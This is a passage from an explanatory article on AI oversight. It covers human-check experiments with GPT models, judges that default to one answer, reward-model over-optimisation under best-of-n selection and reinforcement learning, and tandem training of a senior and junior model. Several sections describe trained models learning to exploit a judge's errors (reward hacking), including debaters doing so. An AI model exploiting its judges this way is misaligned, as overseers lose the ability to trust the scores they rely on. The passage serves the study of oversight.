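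Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone answered 75% correctly, people who talked to it 69%, and people who also read short arguments for both options 73%. In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

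The group with suggestions got 73% right and the other group 74%. Both would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4, without roughly 16 hours of research. On questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, the research made people more confident in its answer. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for those questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer, so better guidance might have produced a better result. The experiments also didn't test a full debate.

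A judge in a dual-output system can default to the slow answer whenever it can't tell which answer is right. This may give high accuracy, because the slow answer is usually right, but it isn't independent oversight. An operator can test for this by measuring how often the judge rejects wrong slow answers to questions the judge can't answer itself.

### Choosing between answers and training against the judge

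How much an imperfect judge can be trusted also depends on how strongly the rest of the system exploits its mistakes. A judge that picks between two finished answers can only choose from what it receives. If developers also train the answering model on the judge's scores, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the judge's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

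Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in experiments that became the standard reference. They expressed the strength of optimisation as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original answers and the optimised ones, the same measure of distance that LightReasoner uses. For best-of-n sampling from one model, they used the formula:

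KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. For two answers, the formula gives 0.693 − 0.5, or about 0.19 nats.

| Number of answers (n) | KL in nats | Most often the chosen answer can outscore a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), a limit that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). They also showed that the KL formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value as many papers had assumed. The formula can be far above the true divergence when a model often repeats the same answer. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and the judge prefers one of them, the true divergence is 0.13 nats for two samples and never exceeds 0.69, however many samples the judge compares.

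Choosing between two samples applies only weak selection pressure because it can at most double the probability of any answer. If one answer in a million contains a trick that fools the judge, at most two in a million chosen answers will contain it. Training on the judge's choices can make the trick routine, because each success makes it more common in the next round.

The figure of 0.19 nats is only a guide for a dual-output system, because its fast and slow answers come from different distributions. If the fast route sometimes gives an answer that the slow route never would, the system's divergence from the slow route is infinite, even if the answer is harmless. But the system can return only what one of its routes produced, so the probability that it returns a given answer is still at most the sum of the two routes' probabilities of producing it. This limit is reassuring only if the routes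 rarely produce answers that fool the judge. Such answers may already be common if an earlier stage of training used the same judge, or one with the same weaknesses.

To see what happens under stronger pressure, Gao and colleagues needed a cheap substitute for human opinion. They used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers against the smaller models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

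gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL

α and β depend on the judge. Suppose the curve peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The second term then removes about 11% of the first term's gain with two samples, half of it at the peak, and all of it at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the gold score well when they tested it with 60,000.

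Random error in the judge can't easily explain the fall. If its score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves of the same width, then on average half of any increase in score would be a real gain in quality, and quality would never decline. The judge must have made more exploitable errors.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but the curve had a different shape and extended to much larger values of KL divergence. A model can change in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting its score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare selection with training. The curves for the two methods look more alike when plotted against the judge's own score.

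How much optimisation a judge can withstand depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further real improvement and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with judges of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the 2022 work, a larger reward model took the place of people, so the results don't capture any errors it shares with the smaller models.

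*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same problem with language models as judges. It describes models that were trained on small judges' scores and checked independently by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Every trained model eventually earned very high scores from its own judge. The independent score collapsed when the small judges didn't reason, and it peaked higher and fell less when they reasoned first. Reasoning therefore seems to make a judge harder to exploit, but not safe to train against indefinitely.

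*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that choosing among many answers also over-optimises a judge with a fixed amount of error. Debate may reduce this problem without removing it. Carro and colleagues report that in one 2026 experiment, training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

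An operator can limit the risk by not using the judge to train the answering model, and by having people or a different judge check a sample of the judge's choices. If the judge is used in training, it is no longer really separate from the model, and replacing the judge won't undo what the model learned from it.

### Training the expert to stay understandable

An expert-novice pair can also serve oversight without any choice between answers. If a weaker judge can't follow the expert's reasoning, one option is to train the expert to reason in a way that it can. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, do this by making the two models write solutions together. They call the stronger model the senior and the weaker one the junior:

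1. Both models receive the same problem.
2. At the start of each new word, a virtual coin toss decides which of them writes it.
3. A program checks the final answer against the answer key.
4. If the answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write that way again. The junior never changes.

A joint solution succeeds only if the junior can continue from what the senior has written without making a fatal mistake. If the task is to prove a formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, the junior will probably be unable to continue from an advanced technique but may manage with a simple step-by-step argument. The method doesn't require anyone to define what makes reasoning understandable, and the senior works alone after training.

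West and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with two versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The senior had trained on the benchmark's solutions and picked up their special notation for sums, which the junior didn't use. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning left it at 99%, so the handoffs caused the change. In other tests, the junior worked in a different language, such as German or Bulgarian, and the senior switched to it.

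The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still well above the junior's 24%. The handoffs may not have caused the drop, because the same simple training method also lowered accuracy without handoffs, from 40% to 34%.

Dropping an unfamiliar notation is much easier than explaining an idea that the junior couldn't have thought of. The training also relied on an answer key, which developers don't have for the questions where they most need oversight. If a fallible judge provided the reward instead, the senior could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in any other training. The junior's ability to continue an argument also doesn't show that it can check the argument, since a false argument in plain words may be as easy to continue as a true one.
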